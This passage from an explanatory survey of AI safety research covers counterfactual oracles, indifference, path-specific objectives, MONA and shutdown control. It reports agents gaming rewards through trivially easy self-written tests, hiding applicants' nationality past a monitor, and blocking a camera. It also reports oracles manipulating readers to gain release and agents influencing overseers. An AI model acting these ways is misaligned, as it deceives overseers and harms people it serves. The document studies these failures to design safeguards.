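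The counterfactual learner avoids all these faults, but the test favours it because the designers built it to follow the mother's answer and then scored it by that answer. An agent built to follow the father's answer would do equally well if scored by his. An agent that learned what the mother wanted and then did the opposite would also be uninfluenceable. The method protects whatever link the designers make between the world and the reward function, even if that link is wrong.

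Holtman makes a related objection in a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose designers permanently fix a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this function, so the process passes the test. But the test doesn't protect the people whose behaviour the function measures, and the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

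Working out what would have happened without the agent may also be hard. One way to do it is to assume that a rare but possible event occurred, such as a fault that kept the agent switched off. In a comment on Armstrong's post *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. An agent that assumes something nearly impossible has happened may conclude that its whole picture of the world is an illusion.

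### What an honest answer is worth

Indifference is a different way to remove the incentive to manipulate people's answers, but an indifferent agent lacks something that an uncertain agent has. Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* compares an indifferent agent with one that is unsure which of two utility functions is right and expects to find out from people.

Suppose the furnace's owners will telephone to say whether they want glass or bricks, and the agent thinks either answer equally likely. The right product is worth 10 units if it is glass and 4 if it is bricks, and the wrong product is worth nothing. If the call can't get through, the agent makes glass and expects 5 units. If it does get through, the agent makes what the owners ask for, so it expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$ units. It will therefore give up as much as 2 units to keep the line working. Armstrong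 argues more generally that an agent never expects to do worse by having more information, so an uncertain agent has a reason to protect its means of learning. But if this agent treats the owners' answer as determining which product is right, it can do better still by persuading them to say "glass", which guarantees 10 units.

An indifferent agent that starts out making glass expects 10 units whatever happens, since it receives a compensatory reward of 6 if the owners ask for bricks. It gains nothing by persuading them, and it would let the line go dead to save a hundredth of a unit. A counterfactual learner, rewarded for making what the owners would have asked for if it had left them alone, can be added to the comparison:

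| | Line is dead | Owners answer freely | Agent talks them into "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain agent that takes their word as final | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Indifferent agent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual learner | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The counterfactual learner has a reason to keep communication with its owners open but none to manipulate them, since it cannot learn what they would have said from an answer it has manipulated them into giving. For the same purpose, Armstrong considered a compensatory reward that would make both answers equally valuable to the uncertain agent while preserving its incentive to hear them, but he could not get this to work. A commenter who had talked to him said the difficulty was that an agent's prospects change as it acts, so no fixed compensation stays correct.

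Another commenter argued that the uncertain agent manipulates people only because it treats what they say as the truth. If it treated their answer as evidence, and knew that its own persuasion could also make them say "glass", it would gain nothing by persuading them. The commenter added that nobody knows how to specify the world model such an agent would need. The counterfactual learner needs less, because its designers only have to define a default policy and the answer that policy would have led to.

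Even so, designers have to do this before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers who want to avoid rigging must work out a great deal in advance, possibly including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. The counterfactual learner also stops valuing the telephone line once it can predict the answer, as the agent in the grid did when it went straight for the money. If the owners switch to bricks because the agent's glass keeps cracking, the agent will carry on making glass, since the owners would still have wanted glass if it had never made any.

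## Predictors scored only when nobody reads the answer, 2017–2026

An AI system that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. An oracle scored on accuracy can raise its score by giving an answer that makes itself true. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a widely trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and a forecast of a fall likewise leads people to sell and prices to fall. Either forecast would be accurate, so the score gives the oracle no reason to pick the one that is better for people. Rubi and Johannes also worry that an oracle could raise its score by making the world easier to predict, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead.

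### Hiding the answer at random

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could earn the highest possible reward by giving an answer that leads people to release it. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to answer well. Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, earns its reward only in rare episodes when nobody reads the answer.

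Once the oracle has answered, a random device decides whether an erasure event $E$ happens. Usually it doesn't. The oracle then gets a reward of 0, its operators switch it off, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If the erasure event does happen, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value $F$, and scores the answer $o$ against it. The reward is

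$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$$

The answer can't change $P(E)$. It also can't change $F$ in an erased episode, because nobody reads it, so $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, o] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer. A message that would persuade people to release the oracle doesn't increase the reward, because it can persuade them only if they read it, and the reward is then always 0.

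*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result with two linked diagrams, one for the actual world and one for the world where nobody reads the answer. Nothing in the actual world affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world, though it still does whenever somebody reads an answer. The oracle answers as if it had no readers, which is another case of effective disbelief.

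Holtman proposed a version in which the erasure happens only in the world model the system uses for planning. The owners then lose no answers, but the system has to work out from that model what would happen if nobody read the answer.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

A score that counts only when nobody reads the forecast leaves out the forecast's effects on its readers. In an invented example, people ask an oracle for the probability that a bank will fail this month. If nobody reads a forecast, the probability is 20%. If depositors read a forecast of 10% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the probability rises to 90%. A lower forecast has no effect on them. The oracle's score is $-(F-o)^2$, where $o$ is its forecast and $F$ is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

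| Forecast | Chance of failure once people read it | Expected score if read answers count | Expected score if only unread answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 20% | 90% | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 | −0.65 |

An oracle scored on answers that people read will forecast a 90% chance that the bank fails, because that forecast causes the run that makes it accurate. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by causing a run. It forecasts 20%, which is the bank's chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast. But depositors do read it and start the same run, so the bank is as likely to fail as it would have been with the first oracle.

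If a failure costs the depositors 1,000 units, publishing the forecast of 20% costs them 700 units on average. As with the furnace agent's cracked lining, the size of the loss doesn't affect the choice, because the loss occurs only in episodes with a reward of 0.

An oracle that isn't searching for harmful answers can still harm the bank, because the harmful answer is also the one with the highest score. Messages that trick people into releasing the oracle should be rare, since very few possible answers would do that and the oracle has no reason to look for them.

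### What readers can do with the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network to forecast their profits. A company's profit when nobody reads the forecast is a whole number from 0 to 25. When people do read it, the profit becomes 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero during training in unread episodes, but not in the others. Even a perfectly trained network would forecast 6 for a company that makes 6 when nobody reads the forecast, and that company would make 7.8 if people read it. The only forecast for that company that stays correct after people read it is 10.5.

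A reader who knows how everyone else will respond can correct for this, here by adding 30% to every forecast, but readers rarely know that. The depositors in the bank example learn only what would have happened if none of them had read the forecast.

For warnings, though, people may need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove false because somebody acted on them. Suppose only a regulator sees the forecast of 20% and lends the bank enough money to survive. The warning was useful, and the bank's survival doesn't lower the counterfactual oracle's score. An oracle scored on answers that people read would have a reason to give warnings that nobody acts on.

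### What training can guarantee

After Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward function at all, Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a simple sequence predictor could replace it. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the machine-learning version as a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers from another source. The system keeps learning while people use it. Its operators choose training cases at random from the questions people are actually asking, but only after the system has answered them. In this version, "erasure" just means choosing a case for training.

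Episodes in which nobody reads the answer might be a poor guide to those in which someone does. Wei Dai quotes Christiano's reply that if the system can't predict which of its answers will become training cases, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must behave well on the others. This addresses the worry that the unread episodes might contain unusual questions, but it doesn't show that the world responds to a read answer as it does to an unread one. The bank's oracle behaves identically in both kinds of episode, but the bank fails 20% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

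Operators also need discipline to keep the training cases uncontaminated. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who lose an answer will ask the same question again in different words. The system then learns from a world that its answers on the topic have influenced. Operators sometimes also have to do work they would rather skip. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, they ask whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, so that the automatic system has a result to score against.

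Wei Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call the design both safe and useful. He lists several dangers that it doesn't remove. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will seize control of its reward, and give an answer that helps them. When it tries to predict a person's behaviour, its approximations might lead it to predict something like a person with inhuman values instead. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question.

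In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the correct answers come from the physical world, which the oracle can affect, and that designers who only make the grading system hard to hack are still running a system that looks for ways to hack it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not optimise for hacking the grader. Wei Dai then reasoned that a system that aimed to match its answer to the correct one could still break out and change the correct one, so the designers would need a system that minimises its error "while pretending that it has no causal influence" on the correct answer. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would reliably lead to it.

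### More than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people can read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer, because the first might expect this and take the second one's influence into account.

Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle and ask about the same bank. Each erases 1% of its oracle's answers, independently of the other. When one company hides its forecast, depositors can still read the other company's 99% of the time. If both oracles forecast 20%, the bank will therefore fail in most of the episodes on which either is scored. The best forecast for each becomes

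$$0.01 \times 20\% + 0.99 \times 90\% \approx 89\%$$

Both oracles end up forecasting 89%, almost exactly the forecast an oracle scored on read answers would have given. Neither has an incentive to cause the run, and each correctly predicts the effect of the other's forecast.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same process with OpenAI and DeepMind, whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle adjusts to the other's prediction until they settle on one that comes true when people read it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that the owners could avoid this by using the same random numbers, so that all the oracles' answers disappear together. In the bank example, both oracles would then return to 20%. But every owner of an influential oracle would have to take part, including competitors.

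According to Rubi and Johannes, avoiding the problem altogether would require oracles to predict a world where no oracle can exist. Nobody knows how to train for this, because no real episode takes place in such a world. That world would also be so different from ours that some answers would be of little use. Rubi and Johannes think these predictions might still provide helpful research on aligning AI with human values, but not good policies for delaying the use of advanced AI. They suggest that oracles instead predict a world in which a much simpler oracle, with a fixed set of probabilities, gives the answers. That world would be closer to ours, though somebody would still have to choose the simple oracle.

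### Predictors trained on a fixed record

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more recent design, Scientist AI, which does not use erasure and keeps everything that happens after an answer out of the training signal. Its central component is a predictor that only estimates probabilities. The design requires every question to have exactly one correct probability, because a system that could choose among several might choose the one that changes events in a dangerous way. The system would have such a choice, for example, if it were asked what follows from an impossible event, because any probability would then satisfy the training objective. A counterfactual oracle whose operators never erased anything would have the same fault, since every answer would have an expected reward of 0.

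Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how to train this predictor. The designers collect a dataset $D_n$ and keep it fixed. Most text goes into it as a record that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor does not have to treat the claim as true. The predictor learns to approximate

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

which is the probability of $y$ given $x$ and the dataset, starting from a broad prior $P_0$. Nothing in the training may reward a predictor, or select one version over another, because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. If people later record those consequences, the records can go into the dataset for a future predictor, but they never affect the current training run. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

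Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the predictor can say what its own answers would cause. If somebody asks how likely the bank is to fail after the release of a 20% forecast, an accurate predictor says 90%. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a forecast $q$ that the predictor would still give after taking the release of $q$ into account:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

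For the bank, only a forecast of 90% meets this condition, so the rule alone would lead the system to publish the same forecast as the manipulative oracle.

A guardrail is meant to prevent this. The designers name a harmful event, such as the bank's failure, and the predictor estimates how much releasing the forecast would raise the event's log-odds compared with saying nothing. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 20% to 90% adds about 3.6 to the log-odds, so a system with a limit of 1 would withhold the forecast. The system as a whole can therefore account for harm that Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward leaves out, if the designers named that harm beforehand. If several forecasts would remain true after release, the scaffold may choose the safest. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the code chooses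 by explicit rules that people can audit.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the harmful event too much even with the guardrail in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times training can multiply that share. They expect both to be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training gives no direct reward for them. But they concede that nobody can directly compute either in practice. The theorem also doesn't establish that the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect predictor. That is a separate assumption, and it matters because the bank's trouble starts with an error-free forecast.

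Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in their formal definition of consequence-invariance. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step up comes true. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting more steps up below 10 and more steps down above it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it must treat up and down symmetrically, which means forecasting exactly 50% at 0. It can still steer the number towards 0, because that behaviour stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them, but Bengio and colleagues don't analyse either question. They add that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

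The paper's argument does not cover several dangers already raised against oracles, including honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors. The paper sets requirements for a system but does not report building one. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

The guardrail checks one release at a time, and Bengio and colleagues say that acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. With a limit of 1, ten forecasts that each added 0.5 to the log-odds would all pass, but together they would raise the bank's chance of failure from 20% to 97%. The guardrail also relies on silence being the cautious choice, and they say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. The bank could be one of these, because depositors who know that the system withholds a forecast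 when publishing it would cause a run may take its silence as a reason to withdraw their money.

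## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone, 2019–2025

A counterfactual oracle can start a bank run without gaining anything from it, and agents that take actions themselves can also cause harm they don't benefit from. In papers published from 2019 onwards, Everitt, Carey and their co-authors used diagrams to work out which things an agent could benefit from changing. The diagrams also show what else the agent can change, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

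### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of labelled points joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Some points are the agent's decisions, some are the utility it receives, and the rest are other features of the situation. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. No arrow leaves a utility point, and the arrows never form a loop.

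Suppose a recommender earns reward for clicks and shows a user one post today and another tomorrow. The figures in this example are invented. The user clicks a calm post today with probability 0.30 and is unchanged by it, so they also click tomorrow's post with probability 0.30. They click an angry post today with probability only 0.25, but it agitates them and raises the probability that they click tomorrow's post to 0.50. The angry post brings 0.75 expected clicks in total and the calm one 0.60, so the recommender shows the angry post.

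To find out whether the recommender has an incentive to change the user's opinions, keep its best decision but give the user the opinions they would have had after the other post. Here the user still sees the angry post today but stays calm, and the expected clicks fall from 0.75 to 0.55. The change in opinions was therefore a means of getting clicks. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable $X$ if, for some alternative decision $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

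$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

where $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken after decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when only $X$ changes in this way.

They prove that one can often answer the question from the diagram alone, without knowing the probabilities or payoffs. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. If there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and payoffs creates the incentive, though perhaps not the one that describes the real system. Otherwise, no choice does.

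The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the recommender would gain if it could set them. But they precede its decision, so no arrow runs from the decision to them and it has no incentive to control them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, criticised an earlier analysis for overstating an agent's incentives by including events that the agent cannot feasibly bring about. The reason for leaving such events out, given in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), is that incentives should help to predict what an agent will do.

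The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its results are only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of what affects what.

### An arrow cut in the score and left in the world

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts, instead of the clicks its posts actually get. The model has to predict what the user would click given their original opinions. If it learned from users who had already read a series of posts, its predictions would include the effect of those posts on their opinions. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered by itself.

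This cuts one arrow in the calculation of the score:

```
In the world

  posts ------> opinions ------> clicks
    |                              ^
    +------------------------------+

In the score

  posts --X     opinions ------> scored clicks
    |           (original)         ^
    +------------------------------+
```

No path now runs from the posts through the opinions to the score, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. But the posts affect the user's real opinions exactly as before.

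Whether the user ends up better off depends on how the posts compare once the arrow is gone:

| Post | Chance of a click today | Real chance of a click tomorrow | Real total | Total with original opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Angry | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Angry, slightly catchier | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

With the new score, the recommender chooses the calm post over the ordinary angry one, as intended. But it chooses the catchier angry post over the calm one, for a gain of 0.01, and the user gets just as worked up as before. The new score removes the 0.20 clicks that the recommender used to gain from the user's anger, but it doesn't penalize the recommender for causing that anger.

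### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues turn this repair into a general method. They apply it to what they call delicate state, which is any part of the world that is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. They list several reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

- There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values, as with people's political views.
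- A ranking may exist, but the designers can't be trusted to describe it.
- The agent may be able to disable the penalty, for example if the delicate thing is the code that calculates its reward.
- The law may forbid the agent to aim at a particular value, such as the market price of an asset.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

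Let $Z$ be the delicate state. The path-specific objective scores an action $a$, up to a constant, as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action. The action can affect everything in the calculation except the delicate state. Causal indifference is a special case in which the agent ignores its effect on the button.

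A designer can fill in $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding that state at its present value. The result must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Experiments on real users generally can't supply these values, except for effects that take a single time step. Suppose a post makes a user visit the site more often, and frequent visits both produce clicks and change opinions. The designer needs to know what would happen if visits increased but opinions developed as though they hadn't, and no real user is ever in that position. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the objective in simulation or with further assumptions.

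### The ice cream and the person on the path

The first test of the method used a tiny simulated world in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 unit and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river to clear the way. The person's position is the delicate state, so the score is calculated as if that position stayed at its present value.

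An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent is scored as though the person stayed on the path whatever it did, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. To compare the agents, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated what each would earn if pushing the person lost 11 units, a penalty that none of the agents received in training:

| Agent | Reward | Reward with the penalty for pushing |
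|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with one action in ten random | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short path, because its next decision starts from the person's new position. Farquhar and colleagues think designers would often want this, since the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them.

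The path-specific agent is still indifferent to pushing people. Suppose the first push also shook a coin worth 0.01 units out of the person's pocket. Pushing and then taking the long path would score 1.01, while taking the long path straight away would score 1, so the agent would push the person into the river. A furnace agent that switches off its temperature display to save a little effort makes the same kind of choice.

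### Recommendations that go on changing tastes

Side effects did appear in the second experiment, which used an existing simulation in which neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who get recommendations they like visit more often, and by assumption all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Without repair, the networks gradually encourage predictable users to visit more and to develop even more predictable tastes.

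Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could try to influence. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, to exclude the effect of recommendations on tastes. Over 2,000 steps and 100 runs, all three ways of filling in the default slowed the drift in tastes. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the two simpler methods. None of the three meaningfully reduced the accuracy of the recommendations, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

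Users' tastes still drifted. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster, because it kept showing people the topics they already liked. An alternative method regularly moved the networks between groups of users. This produced less drift at first, because the moves slowed learning, but more in the end, because they made the recommendations more accurate.

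The experiment shows that good service alone can produce the change the designers were trying to prevent. The effect was built in by assuming that people come to like what they see, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people.

### When the side effect is harmless

Like the puzzle box, the delicate thing must also be stable, or an agent without the incentive can still harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare stability to safety in computing, as opposed to security. A website that makes people type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who means to delete it. Path-specific objectives suit systems like this, which are safe but not secure. The researchers suggest looking for stability in things that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward, and in things that already withstand pressure from many sides,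 such as political preferences.

An agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state, such as users' views, can still cause harm when the actions that score well also push that state in a bad direction. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of users whose most interesting content, given their present views, is also the content that would radicalise them. The recommender then radicalises them as reliably as if it had an incentive to. The same objective would do much less harm if the most interesting posts pushed different users in different directions, or if people soon returned to their earlier views.

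A supervisor's knowledge is probably less stable than a political opinion, because it goes out of date if an agent simply stops reporting. People who don't know the current situation can hardly be vigilant, that is, ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse.

### Preferences that would have formed without the AI

The choice of a default causes problems of its own, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose way of rating outcomes, written $\theta$, can change over time and under the AI's influence. They compare eight objectives for an AI that serves such a person. One of them, which they call the natural shifts objective, rates what really happens by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing:

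$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $R_\theta$ is the reward a person in state $\theta$ would assign. Carroll and colleagues consider path-specific objectives implicitly similar.

They worked out the best policy under this objective in five small examples:

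| Person | What they would think without the AI | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Dislikes conspiracy theories | Never shows him any | He stays as he was |
| Diana, tired on the sofa | Doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her | Leaves her alone | She never gets the energy that would make her welcome the nudges |
| Derek | Longs to be a poet, but does nothing about it | Urges him to become one | He becomes a poet and hates it |
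| A reader | Trusts the site and enjoys clickbait | Keeps showing clickbait | They become disillusioned with the site |
| Charlie | Aims to drink two units of water a day, but drinks one | Makes him anxious, so that he aims for three | He drinks two and is unhappier |

Charlie always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Left alone, he rates his day at −1. Once he is anxious enough to aim for three units, he drinks two, which his former self would have rated at 0. The objective therefore counts the anxiety as an improvement, although the real Charlie now rates his day at −5.

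In the last three examples, the harm appears only in the person's later feelings, which the objective replaces with the feelings they would have had otherwise. The score therefore doesn't reflect Derek's misery or the reader's disillusionment, just as the score based on the unpressed case didn't reflect the cracked furnace lining. A path-specific objective would make the same mistakes with Derek and the reader if it treated their feelings as the delicate state. It would probably do better with Charlie, because it would also hold his aims fixed when calculating how much he drinks, so the agent would gain nothing by making him anxious.

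Carroll and colleagues also use a broader definition of an incentive for influence, which includes side effects. Under this definition, an objective creates an incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. For example, an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible has no instrumental control incentive on anyone's opinions, but if random behaviour happens to change them, every optimal policy will do so. They cite the drift in the recommender simulation as a reason for preferring the broader definition. It is more useful to a designer who wants to know what an agent will do to people, though the narrower definition is better for finding out whether the agent would look for new ways to influence them.

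One could forbid any departure from the way preferences would have developed. In most of their examples, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. They also propose permitting influence if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would prefer the result to inaction. This protects Derek but still leaves Diana on the sofa.

Carroll and colleagues gave the examples of Bob and Diana the same mathematical structure. Bob would come to enjoy conspiracy theories once he had seen them, and Diana would come to welcome the nudges to exercise once she had exercised. No formula of this kind can therefore protect Bob and also help Diana. Anyone who thinks only Diana's change is for the better is relying on something the model leaves out.

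These toy examples show only that each objective can fail, and they assume that the designer knows every preference a person might have and how each would change. Even with that knowledge, the default is sometimes arbitrary. In the news example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, though a news site has to show something and could have chosen otherwise.

### Approval in place of later consequences

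Shortening the period over which an agent's reward counts can also remove an incentive. If an AI's reward is whatever Bob's current self would give it, the AI loses 100 units on the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 on each later one. Converting him produces a net gain only from the third step onwards, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would not do it. But a short horizon makes clickbait more attractive, because the reader's disillusionment comes later. An agent that ignores the future also can't plan anything useful.

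Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the one-step horizon and let an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step $i$, training favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the current state, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the rewards the agent really receives later.

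MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. According to the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the current state and its two current rewards, but not later states or rewards. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a hack that would earn reward later.

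MONA isn't a counterfactual objective, because it rewards the agent for what it does in the real situation, not in an imaginary one specified by the designer. In the furnace example, an agent scored only on the unpressed case chooses plan A. Under MONA, if choosing a plan counts as one step, an overseer who expects a press with probability 0.2 would estimate plan A at −12 and plan B at 9, so the agent would learn to choose plan B. The overseer can also mark the agent down for switching off the temperature display. But an overseer who didn't know that an emergency stop cracks the lining would approve plan A, and the agent would have no reason to correct them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent also still has an incentive under MONA to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a poor action look promising.

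### What MONA achieved in tests

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, since this made the second step's reward easier to earn. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the agent's reward for writing the tests came only from their rating, so it gained nothing by making the next step easier. Its measured reward was lower than with ordinary training, but its code was better. These results are averages over ten training runs for each method.

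In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application, then used the summary to accept or reject it. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent kept the average monitor penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply, which showed that it had learned to get the information past the monitor. The MONA agent's performance hardly changed, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

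The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earns 1 unit for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 units per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which also made it more likely to block the camera.

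The MONA paper also describes an auction between two agents, in which ordinary training was expected to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored this strategy but never settled on it, so the experiment gave no evidence about whether MONA would prevent it.

### What the approval costs

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the fixed model's decision, and nationality affected the loans again. A prediction market could fail similarly if traders noticed the hidden information and correctly predicted a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

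So the overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good, and the agent misses any plan whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a mistake, but it proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning such a move. In theory, the loss is limited, because the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the reward that expert would go on to get after each action.

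MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still usually detect and correct. The method doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which might mean very small steps for a very capable system.

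Even a perfectly trained agent might take the first step of a harmful strategy because that step looks good by itself, and then find the next step equally rewarding when it gets there. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such strategies, because outcomes that look good but are bad should be hard to reach by accident, though they couldn't prove this. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring a higher reward. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 units in total, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

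## What indifference needs in order to keep humans in control, 2023

An agent that gains nothing by interfering with people may still leave them unable to stop it when they should. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt ask what else must be true for people to be able to rely on a shutdown request. They set out conditions on how an agent and a person behave together, then check whether the indifference designs meet them. They use definitions, proofs and small examples, and run no experiments.

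### The shutdown problem

The model follows a single request from start to finish:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

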